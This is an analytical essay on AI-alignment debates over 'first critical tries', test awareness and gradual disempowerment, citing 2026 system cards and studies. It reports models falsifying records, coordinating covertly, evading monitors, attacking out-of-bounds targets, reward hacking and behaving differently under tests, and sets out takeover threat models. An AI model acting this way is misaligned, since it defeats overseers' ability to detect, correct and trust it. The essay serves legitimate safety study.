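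NASA landed Viking 1 on Mars in 1976. No technician could reach it, so its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, they sent an update to stop its ageing battery from running too low. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. With the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

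Yudkowsky argues that the radio link did not make the lander any easier to reach once the link itself failed. He compares the link to an aircraft's wings, which hold the aircraft up but do not remove its weight. With AI, the equivalent of the radio link is the developers' ability to notice a fault, stop the system and retrain it. A mistake that damaged this ability could be permanent even if it looked minor. For example, it might let a system falsify its own records, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

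Viking 1 also shows how useful an imperfect means of repair can be. NASA planned for the lander to work for about 90 days, but it lasted more than six years.

Yudkowsky's second example, Mars Observer, cost $813 million and left Earth in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess is that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no ground test had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky thinks this preparation helped the mission come close to success but was not enough.

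NASA got another chance with Mars Global Surveyor, which carried copies of several of the lost instruments and reached Mars in 1997. Yudkowsky grants that the loss was final for the mission but not for humanity. The example is therefore good evidence that careful people can fail at something new, but it isn't evidence about whether people would survive a failure with superintelligence.

His third example is a failure that a country had no chance to correct. In 1929, France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts designed around the lessons of the First World War. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an invading army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, which would give France time to bring up troops. In May 1940, the German army crossed the forest quickly, with enough air cover to keep French bombers away, and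 France fell.

French soldiers fought many separate engagements in that war, and losing one did not mean losing the country. Yudkowsky argues that these engagements, together with the forts and the planning, still made up a single attempt to defend France. Similarly, a company can redesign a shoe many times but usually gets only one chance to survive as a start-up. He calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that a project allows second chances because its parts do. If he is right, developers could correct thousands of faults in chatbots and still have only one attempt at the whole transition to superintelligence.

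He treats gradual progress the same way. German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its forts between the first and the last. A plan to have several superintelligences police one another would also be part of the one attempt, because if the whole plan failed, nobody would be left to try another.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that Germany's attack was a one-time gamble too, and it succeeded. Having only one try therefore doesn't make failure likely. The commenter, who largely shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, thinks the danger also depends on how different the real attempt is from the rehearsals and how hard the task is.

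Another commenter said all three cases depended on how fast something goes off course compared with how fast people can correct it. Viking's controllers lost the ability to correct anything, Mars Observer's controllers never saw the vapour building up, and France misjudged both speeds. The same comparison applies to growing capability and the time a repair takes, except that in these three cases the time available for repair can suddenly fall to zero.

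Yudkowsky concludes that people should not attempt to build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, however carefully they prepare. He says good engineers in unforgiving fields succeed partly because they refuse projects they don't understand. If someone asked an aerospace engineer to make a contagious virus that stops people ageing, NASA's safety procedures would not help, because nobody knows what a working version of such a virus would look like. He believes people understand ageing much better than the inner workings of language models. His case depends heavily on this comparison, which he states but does not demonstrate. Someone who thought researchers understood AI models fairly well could accept all three historical lessons and still think the project worth attempting.

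### What people can learn beforehand

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect disaster, in which he wrote that alignment had to work on the "first critical try". The best-known reply is Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He accuses Yudkowsky of often confusing the two claims.

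He argued that researchers can already build and study small models of alignment failures. They can set standards for understanding a model's inner workings and check whether they have met those standards. They can even study in advance how an AI might fake good behaviour to deceive its developers, although Yudkowsky expects that problem to hide other problems.

Christiano also disputed the size of the change between the safe period and the dangerous one. Yudkowsky had described the move from low to high intelligence as a drastic change in a system's operating conditions. Christiano replied that developers can keep training the system as its intelligence gradually increases, instead of perfecting a method on a weak system and then applying it to a vastly stronger one. Each correction would then have to hold only across a small change.

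He compared AI training to animal breeding. He thought that if people had bred humans for friendliness, the results would probably be friendly across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it might work until ability was far beyond today's level, though he expected it to break down eventually. The comparison therefore supports careful, continuous training up to some level of ability, but it doesn't show that the method would work for every level of superintelligence.

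Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. People usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails, but he expects that "reality won't 'force us' to solve alignment until it's too late." An AI company might sell a badly aligned system profitably for years, whereas an aircraft maker loses customers when its planes crash. Christiano concludes that having to succeed on the critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists. An institution would have to act on careful reasoning before a disaster forced it to.

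In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to work out what the phrase "first critical try" means. Carlsmith points out that sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to deadly poison in the water. A poisoned drinker would not learn from the failure, but nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. A small experiment near a supervolcano is a critical try with respect to somehow setting off an eruption that kills everyone. All existential risks are like this by definition, since nobody could learn from human extinction. Carlsmith therefore thinks the important question is how likely the failure is.

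In 2026 a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised a similar objection by asking whether there is any extinction problem that people have more than one chance to solve. If there isn't, calling AI a one-shot problem adds nothing to calling it an extinction problem. Another commenter replied that a critical try is different from a deadline. If an asteroid is far enough away, people have limited time to deflect it, but they can send a second mission if the first fails. A shield close to the Earth would be a critical try, because nobody would know whether it worked until the asteroid arrived. Launching a superintelligence would also be a critical try, because the superintelligence could stop people from launching another.

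Carlsmith adds that people sometimes do get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing. They manage it by practising in safer settings that closely resemble the real one. In May 1969, two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and returned safely. Only the last part of the descent, the landing and the take-off remained untried. The programme had also survived a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967, after which engineers redesigned the spacecraft.

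A rehearsal for superintelligence equivalent to Apollo 10 would need a system that had nearly all the abilities required to overpower humanity but that developers could still reliably switch off. Nobody knows whether such a system would resemble a superintelligence as closely as Apollo 10 resembled Apollo 11. Carlsmith sees this as a central part of the worry about first critical tries. It is a claim about whether developers can learn enough from safe practice, and it needs its own argument.

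Carlsmith also distinguishes not knowing whether a danger exists from needing great skill to avoid it. A developer might think there is a 10% chance that a system is only pretending to be aligned. Present training methods might never produce such systems, in which case even a careless developer would be safe. Releasing the system would still be frightening, because nobody would know that beforehand. But the 10% estimate doesn't imply that someone must discover a perfect method first to avoid disaster.

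### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith locates the critical try using the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which an AI system or a group of them could disempower humanity if it tried. Until AI reaches that position, people are safe because it could not take over, and afterwards they are safe only if it chooses not to. He describes four ways AI could have such an advantage and thinks people have a better chance of preventing some than others.

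| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | Can people prevent AI from having it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, with no help from other agents | Plausibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any single agent |
| Coordination | A set of agents that are able to act together and choose to | Harder, but they could rely less on AI to restrain AI, or stop agents from coordinating |
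| Short-term correlation | Many agents that all seek power within a short period, without planning it together | Harder still, because preventing coordination isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents that seek power over a longer period, without planning it together | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have more time to notice and correct each case |

The best defence against a single dangerous AI agent may increase the danger from a group of agents. People might need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to supervise an assistant they cannot understand. No agent could then take over alone, but all of them together might be able to. Carlsmith suggests relying where possible on tools that have no goals of their own, on technology whose workings humans can check, and on defences that require fewer resources than attacks. He also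 thinks it is worth studying how to keep agents from communicating in secret.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that this last measure would be difficult, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation but coordinated through their improvised message board.

Agents might also act at the same time without communicating. Carlsmith gives the example of a war or natural disaster that makes it easier for any AI to seize power, which would give many systems a reason to try at once. One agent's open rebellion could also encourage others to join. Carlsmith counts copies of a single model as one agent if they all work towards the same goal in the world, so a model running on a million machines could have a unilateral advantage even if each copy was weak.

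None of this requires a sharp boundary between safe and dangerous systems. Carlsmith notes that a takeover attempt would succeed with some probability, which might rise with each successive system. As an invented example, one model might have a 1% chance, the next 10% and the one after that 60%. Developers could pass through the dangerous range without knowing it, and they might face another critical try when they built a stronger system. People could also lose control gradually, without any AI ever having a decisive advantage.

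Developers can also face a critical try when they judge what an AI is able to do. If they release a system because they believe it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, everyone's safety depends on their being right. If the system had a hidden dangerous ability, as GPT-5.6 Sol had a hidden skill at games, the critical try could happen before anyone realised it was happening.

### Anything or enough?

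In the comments below *Irretrievability*, one reader quoted Christiano, Carlsmith and others as examples of people who had misrepresented Yudkowsky's point. A long argument followed about whether they had. Another commenter said Yudkowsky had always been asking whether people could learn enough from weaker systems, not whether they could learn anything. Showing that people can learn something from weaker systems doesn't answer that question, just as telling a painter that selling paintings brings in money doesn't tell her whether she will sell enough to cover the rent.

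This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. But it also shows a gap in his essay, because his historical examples don't establish how much people can learn from weaker AI systems or how much they need to learn. One participant in the discussion made this objection, saying that the real disagreement had to be about how much carries over from weaker systems.

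The alignment researcher Sam Marks agrees that there will be critical tries, because at each level of AI capability there is some probability of a catastrophe from which people could not recover. He thinks people can change that probability substantially by studying weaker systems, putting them to useful work and strengthening society's defences. How much this helps depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. In his account, the process ends after a limited number of rounds, either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AIs that can manage the remaining dangers. He also thinks Yudkowsky often explains how some of this preparation could fail but rarely addresses the best reasons for expecting it to work.

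Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that "first" and "critical" are both matters of degree. If ten identical capsules have carried astronauts to a space station, the eleventh flight is hardly a first try, even with new astronauts aboard. The first rocket flight to reach orbit is much closer to a first try. He expects several first critical tries with AI, because each generation of systems will help build the next, and people will understand less and less of what is going on.

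Kokotajlo guesses that people would have about a two in three chance of succeeding if there were only one such try and they were as overoptimistic as usual. Two independent tries at those odds would both succeed only 44% of the time. He also expects poor scientific understanding, secrecy and competition between companies to lower the odds. Overall, he put the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies go ahead with their plans to race. These figures are his judgement, and he said he had no good quantitative method for reaching them.

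If "first" and "critical" are matters of degree, people may be able to reduce both. Kokotajlo suggests that they could make a future attempt less of a first by running massive, very realistic tests, provided the AI cannot tell that they are tests. They could make it less critical by adding layers of monitoring and backup that make a failure less likely to become a catastrophe. On this view, whether a mistake can be corrected depends partly on the safeguards around the system, as well as on the system's intelligence.

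### What a record without disasters can prove

Suppose developers have released fifty frontier systems and none has caused a catastrophe. To estimate statistically how reassuring that is, assume that each release has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, independent of the others. The probability of *n* releases without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is the highest rate at which *n* releases would have a 5% chance of producing no failures. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). When *n* is large, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For fifty releases, the bound is about 6%.

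A bound of 6% is not very reassuring for a disaster that could happen only once. If the true rate were that high, the chance of at least one disaster in the next twelve releases would be about 52%. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, developers would need roughly 3,000 releases without a disaster. An aircraft maker using this method alone would need about three billion flying hours without a particular fault to show that it occurs less than once in a billion hours. Aircraft engineers instead combine tests with detailed knowledge of how each part works and fails, but developers know much less about how AI models work and fail.

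Even the 6% figure holds only if the next system comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Yudkowsky makes this point about space probes, where no statistical guarantee is possible because conditions in flight differ from those in testing. Frontier AI systems fit this assumption especially poorly because developers try to make each one more capable than the last.

The problem is worse if none of the fifty systems could have disempowered humanity. Their record would contain no such disaster even if every one of them would have caused it if able. There would be no relevant trials of how a system behaves once it has a real chance to take over, and 3/*n* gives no bound when *n* is zero.

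But people can observe failures short of catastrophe, and count how often models try to get around their instructions, deceive their users or resist control. Christiano and Marks rely on this kind of evidence, which has become fairly plentiful. It shows which faults weaker systems have and whether repairs work on them. Using it to estimate a failure rate for stronger systems, though, requires knowing how much of the pattern would stay the same.

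### How far do lessons carry over?

The two sides disagree mainly about how far lessons from weaker AI apply to AI that could disempower humanity. People could agree on many of the facts and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose, for example, that the dangerous system differs from earlier ones in ten important ways, and each difference has an independent 10% chance of breaking a safeguard. The chance of avoiding disaster is 35% if one break is enough to cause it, and 93% if it takes at least three.

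A commenter said that Yudkowsky thinks one important difference would probably be fatal, and that his critics either expect fewer differences or think safeguards can survive more of them. The calculation also assumes that safeguards break by chance. A hostile superintelligence might look for ways to break several at once, in which case having many would help less than the 93% suggests.

Another commenter compared gradual AI progress to testing whether a nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Exploding a bomb a tenth or a fifth as large doesn't show that the full-sized one is safe. In the 1940s, physicists understood the relevant reactions well enough to rule out the danger correctly by calculation. Even so, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 exploded with a force of about 15 megatons instead of the expected six, because its designers had overlooked the contribution of one form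 of lithium. AI developers have no comparable theory for calculating what happens above the levels they have tested.

Experience with small satellites supports the opposite side to some extent. A former aerospace engineer wrote in the same discussion that until about 2009, roughly half of the cheap satellites known as cubesats never made contact after launch or failed within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%, which the engineer credited mostly to companies that launched many identical satellites and to newcomers who bought parts that had already worked in space. Lessons carried over well because much of the hardware stayed the same. AI developers often reuse methods from one model to the next, but they cannot transfer a proven piece of good behaviour directly from the old model to the new one.

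Developers have some direct experience of moving between models. The LessWrong essay *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* argues that methods that worked on GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to handle one change at a time, such as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. By the time the essay was written, AI was already doing much of the work in AI research, and the sudden jump in capability that Yudkowsky predicted had not happened.

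Commenters on the essay were less reassured. One pointed out that danger can stay near zero for many steps and then rise quickly, even if capability grows in equal steps. An ordinary upgrade might make a model able to fool its testers. Another commenter said that Anthropic's own reports already showed the company becoming less confident that it could verify each new model's alignment. The tests had relied partly on models being too weak to hide bad behaviour, and that weakness was disappearing. A third cited OpenAI's o3, which had a reputation for lying, as a sign that changes between successive models already cause trouble, but accepted that this failure was tolerable at an intermediate stage.

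The incidents of 2026 also provide evidence for both sides. OpenAI's earlier tests became inadequate just because its long-running model worked for longer, but the company could still build new ones. Researchers recognised reward hacking in the Hugging Face attack because they had seen it in much weaker systems, though their solutions carried over less well than their knowledge of the problem.

In 2023, a team at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, much better than its teacher. This suggests that a weak supervisor can bring out abilities it doesn't have itself, which would be useful if humans had to supervise superintelligence. But the experiment only measured how well the model did its tasks, and did not test what a model would do with a real opportunity to escape its supervisor.

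Researchers could measure transfer more directly by taking a safety method developed on one model, applying it unchanged to stronger ones and recording how quickly it loses its effect. No participant in these exchanges did this. One obstacle is that developers usually change a model's design, data and training together, which makes it hard to tell which change made a method fail. Researchers also have no agreed scale for how much two models differ in ways that matter to safety. Companies hold most of the records, and outside critics cannot run the unreleased models.

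The final step is harder to measure than the earlier ones. Testing a method on an AI that could overpower humanity would require building that AI and giving it a real chance to do so. Researchers can only measure how well methods transfer between weaker systems and extrapolate the trend. Christiano expects the trend to be informative because training is continuous, whereas Yudkowsky expects an AI that could overpower humanity to behave differently from one that could not. Good results from weaker models would persuade Christiano much more than Yudkowsky, though a method that failed quickly as models improved should worry them both.

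## Can a system look safer while its faults remain?

People can learn from weaker AI systems only if they can see what goes wrong with them. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that developers may hide faults from themselves when they try to fix them. Training can remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault, so the next system looks safer than it is.

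### How a fault disappears from view

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth thinks that if people can solve alignment this way, humanity will probably survive, so he wants researchers to concentrate on how the cycle breaks down. Two ways were already well known. An AI's capability might jump suddenly, or an AI might behave well to deceive its makers. Wentworth was more interested in failures that can happen without a sudden jump or deception.

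He imagines a software executive who worries about errors and pays programmers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors. Customers have as much trouble as before, but nobody fixes the faults because nobody sees them.

Wentworth believes that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect on AI. In this method, people judge a model's behaviour and developers train it to do more of what people approved of. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version, developed with DeepMind. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that was closer to the goal. A program inferred a scoring rule from those choices, and the AI practised to score well under that rule. It learned to make a simulated figure do a backflip from about 900 pieces of feedback, which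 took a person less than an hour to give.

The method went wrong when it was used to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The evaluators approved because they saw a flat picture. This required no intention to fool anyone, since training strengthened whatever movements looked right.

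OpenAI's researchers noticed the trick and added thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. Defenders of iteration can fairly call this a success. But everybody knows what grasping a ball means, and anyone can check where the hand is in a simulator. People can't so easily check a long piece of research or a plan for securing a network. Training a model on their approval would then favour the mistakes they systematically overlook, even if the model is too weak to plan a deception.

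Wentworth considers it especially likely that an organisation building very capable AI will find problems in advance but not address their causes. Instead, it will train the model until nobody sees the problems any more and treat that as success. After enough rounds, the remaining faults will be the ones its tests cannot detect. If such a fault lasted until a critical try, nobody would have been warned.

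Other faults stay hidden because nobody thinks to look for them. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and publishes the plans without asking whether the design could become a bomb. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. The harm took decades of large-scale use to appear, so no laboratory test would have shown it.

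Wentworth considers the objection that companies and governments reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity is still here. He answers that people with only twentieth-century abilities would have found it hard to wipe out the species. Another explanation is competition, since a company that hides its faults for long enough tends to lose its customers or end up in court, while everyone else carries on. That protection would work for AI as long as the damage stayed within one company.

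Iteration with human feedback repairs some faults and hides others, and it might repair enough to make a system acceptably safe. Researchers have to determine by experiment which effect is larger, and they have learned more about this since 2022.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can undermine the results on which AI safety frameworks depend. It also gives Wentworth's argument a new form, because training could teach a model to behave well only when it recognises a test.

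In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often included statements that it was probably being tested. The researchers found that this awareness reduced misbehaviour and its absence increased it, so some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising tests. In an experimental training run they examined, the share of cases showing such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

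Other researchers have found weaker effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites an experiment in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

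### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the tests below without the safeguards of its public products, and several used situations chosen to provoke misconduct.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
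| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target that was out of bounds, during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Committed a serious act of misconduct in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

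OpenAI wrote the tests in the first two rows after it had finished training Astra. It wrote the third after the Hugging Face attack. It did not build training exercises to match the third, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. Good results on new tests are evidence against the simplest version of Wentworth's worry, in which a model merely stops showing the signs that developers trained against. They are weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests in general.

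Astra seems to recognise tests more often than its predecessor, Sol. In the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still committed about 57% fewer serious acts of misconduct than Sol. This is probably the company's best evidence that the improvement is real, although the remaining tasks may still include some in which a model recognised the test but wrote nothing about it.

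Apollo had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo also found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

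Rodriguez summed this up by saying that the testers could not tell whether Astra was safe and OpenAI released it anyway. That fairly describes Apollo's verdict, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tested Astra, had more definite results. It gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be open by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to get harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

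Astra often considered whether these exercises were simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much that affected its behavior. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the test makes it look worse than it is. But a model can also mistake a real target for a fake one, as Mythos 5 did when it published its malicious package on the real internet. A model's awareness that it may be in a test can therefore make it look either more or less dangerous than it is.

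### A less legible chain of thought

Testers measure awareness mainly by reading the chain of thought, and Astra's is less informative than Sol's. To test this, OpenAI gave a second model only Astra's written reasoning and asked it what Astra had done, for example whether a hint had influenced an answer. The second model generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less. Astra's reasoning often left out evidence that a reader would need, and it was empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's.

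The difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer passages of equal length, but it remained in two of the test settings. In those, a change OpenAI introduced shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's written reasoning gave a plausible justification unrelated to the change. In coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra tended to describe its workaround as a normal way of organising code, whereas Sol had more openly described bypassing the rule. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment. A reader who saw only a model's actions and answers learned more from Astra's than from Sol's.

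Astra can also complete harder tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. In other tests, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection by monitors when told to try. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as both better aligned and harder to monitor than Sol, and concludes that researchers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

OpenAI is confident that the model's design did not cause the change. The LessWrong essay *GPT-6 Astra* questions this, because OpenAI had begun to use recurrent depth, a technique that passes information through the same layers several times so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything.

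Whatever the cause, shorter reasoning makes the figures for test awareness harder to interpret. If Astra's successor mentioned tests in 5% of samples instead of 50%, it might be recognising fewer tests or writing down less of what it recognises.

### What a falling rate can show

Developers would observe less misbehaviour if training had removed a fault, or if it had taught the model to show the fault only outside tests. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the fall in misbehaviour should reassure them when either explanation is possible.

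Suppose developers have retrained a model that often misbehaved. Before testing it again, they think there is a 50% chance that the training repaired the fault, a 20% chance that it hid the fault, and a 30% chance that it changed nothing. The tests then show very little misbehaviour. A repaired model would produce this result 90% of the time, as would a model that hides its fault, but an unchanged model would do so only 5% of the time.

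Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the result under that explanation, then divides each product by their total so that the answers add up to 100%. Here the products are 0.45, 0.18 and 0.015, which total 0.645.

| Explanation | Before the tests | After good results in tests | After good results in unrecognised use as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training repaired the fault | 50% | 70% | 92% |
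| Training hid the fault | 20% | 28% | 8% |
| Training changed nothing | 30% | 2% | Under 1% |

The good results almost rule out the possibility that nothing changed, so the tests were worth running. But they also raise the chance of a hidden fault from 20% to 28%. The odds that the fault was repaired rather than hidden are still five to two, because good results were equally likely in either case. Even a hundred more tests of the same kind would not change those odds.

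The last column adds a different kind of test, in which the developers watch the model in situations it cannot tell apart from ordinary use and again see little misbehaviour. A repaired model would behave this well 90% of the time, a model that hides its fault 20% of the time, and an unchanged model 5% of the time. With this result included, the chance of concealment falls to 8%. The calculation assumes that the two test results are independent under each of the three explanations, which is generous if the same people designed both tests.

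OpenAI's comparison of tasks in which the model showed no sign of recognising a test is an attempt at this second kind of evidence. Its strength depends on how often a model that recognises a test writes that down, and nobody has a good estimate of that rate.

### What would answer Wentworth

Defenders of iteration can point out that faults have kept surfacing. The misconduct of OpenAI's long-running model came to light in use, and tests still catch some faults before release. OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests went badly. These cases show that training has not hidden every fault, but they can't show what share of faults people find, because they include only the faults that were found.

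Developers could estimate that share by having two teams search the same records separately. Suppose one team finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 30 are probably about half of all faults, which would make the total about 60. Together the teams have found 50 different faults, so they have missed about ten. The estimated total is too low if the same thing hides faults from both teams, as it would if both relied on the chain of thought. To answer Wentworth, the teams would have to use different kinds of evidence and each find few faults that the other had missed.

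Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could supply some of that evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites experiments by Hua and colleagues, who altered a model's internal activity so that it acted less as if it were being tested. Testers could use this technique to see how a model behaves when it mistakes a test for real use. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data did, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

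Those three teams knew there was something to find. A convincing result would come from a test in which people examined a frontier model whose faults did not show in its behaviour, without knowing whether it had any. Developers would also have to avoid using the method in training. If they trained a model until the interpretability tool found nothing wrong, they would be selecting for faults that the tool misses, which is how the executive's dashboard went wrong.

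For the same reason, some developers keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during training. If a grader marks down admissions of cheating, a model can raise its score either by not cheating or by not writing about it. A grader that sees only the result does not directly reward silence. The rule is sensible, but Astra suggests that it isn't enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, yet the reasoning still became less legible. The rule would answer Wentworth's argument if increasingly capable models trained under it kept writing reasoning that exposed faults planted by researchers.

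The most ambitious reply is to speed up the repairs. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to correct a small open model that showed it. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know about one further benchmark.

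The agents' leading methods reduced all ten failures, both on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve and on the one they didn't know about. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. This raised the model's score in a simulated audit to 65%, close to the released version's 72%.

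This is Wentworth's cycle of training until the problems disappear, except that AI agents repeat it hundreds of times. One finding supports him. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests of the same failure, but it did when they had to improve several different benchmarks at once. A developer can therefore make it harder for training to hide a fault by measuring the fault in several ways and keeping some of the measures out of training. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, though none of these attempts became a reported result.

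Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to measure. The agents could not have worked on those failures. The experiment also did not test whether the repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

To answer Wentworth, automated researchers would have to reduce faults that nobody had told them about. Someone could plant ten faults in a model, tell the agents about five and measure all ten after training. If the other five shrank too, the training would be addressing causes that the faults shared. If they stayed the same while the model's scores improved, its developers could mistake the better scores for evidence that those faults were gone.

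## What can be lost for good without a sudden catastrophe, and when does waiting pay?

Finding a fault helps only while people can still do something about it. They could lose that ability suddenly, in a takeover by an AI system, or give it up gradually, through releases that each look harmless, perhaps without ever having an accident to investigate.

### Losses that build up

Published model weights are the simplest example, because nobody can recall the copies. Users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards for far less than the original training cost. If researchers find a dangerous ability in the model a year later, the developer can only warn people. Weights shared with a limited group can also leak. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public message board.

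Published models can't be recalled, but how much this matters depends on the model. There is no need to recall GPT-2, for example. Still, the losses add up, because each published model permanently gives everyone, including criminals, access to its abilities. The benefits last too. Hugging Face used a downloadable model to analyse the attack on its servers when commercial models refused, and a hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the supplier raises prices or goes out of business.

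Firms and states can also lose the ability to manage without AI. An office that automates a task stops training people to do it, and after some years nobody there remembers how. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported signs of this at four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced the system to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed to the fall. If the loss of skill is real, switching off a faulty system would leave those clinics worse at finding growths than they were before they adopted it.

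Dependence also gives power to whoever controls the systems. A government that ran its tax offices and armed forces on one company's models would find it hard to overrule that company. A ruler who controlled the models could do without officials and soldiers who might disobey. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and automated forces might have carried out the order.

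Publishing weights works against this concentration of power, because rivals and citizens can run their own copies. But it may also expose people to another irreversible loss, because nobody can recall those copies if the model proves dangerous. If every strong model stays under its developer's control, someone can still withdraw a dangerous one, but only a few companies or governments hold that power.

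### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that changes like these could together cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. According to the paper, ordinary incentives would be enough to cause this, without any single transformative advance in AI or any system turning hostile.

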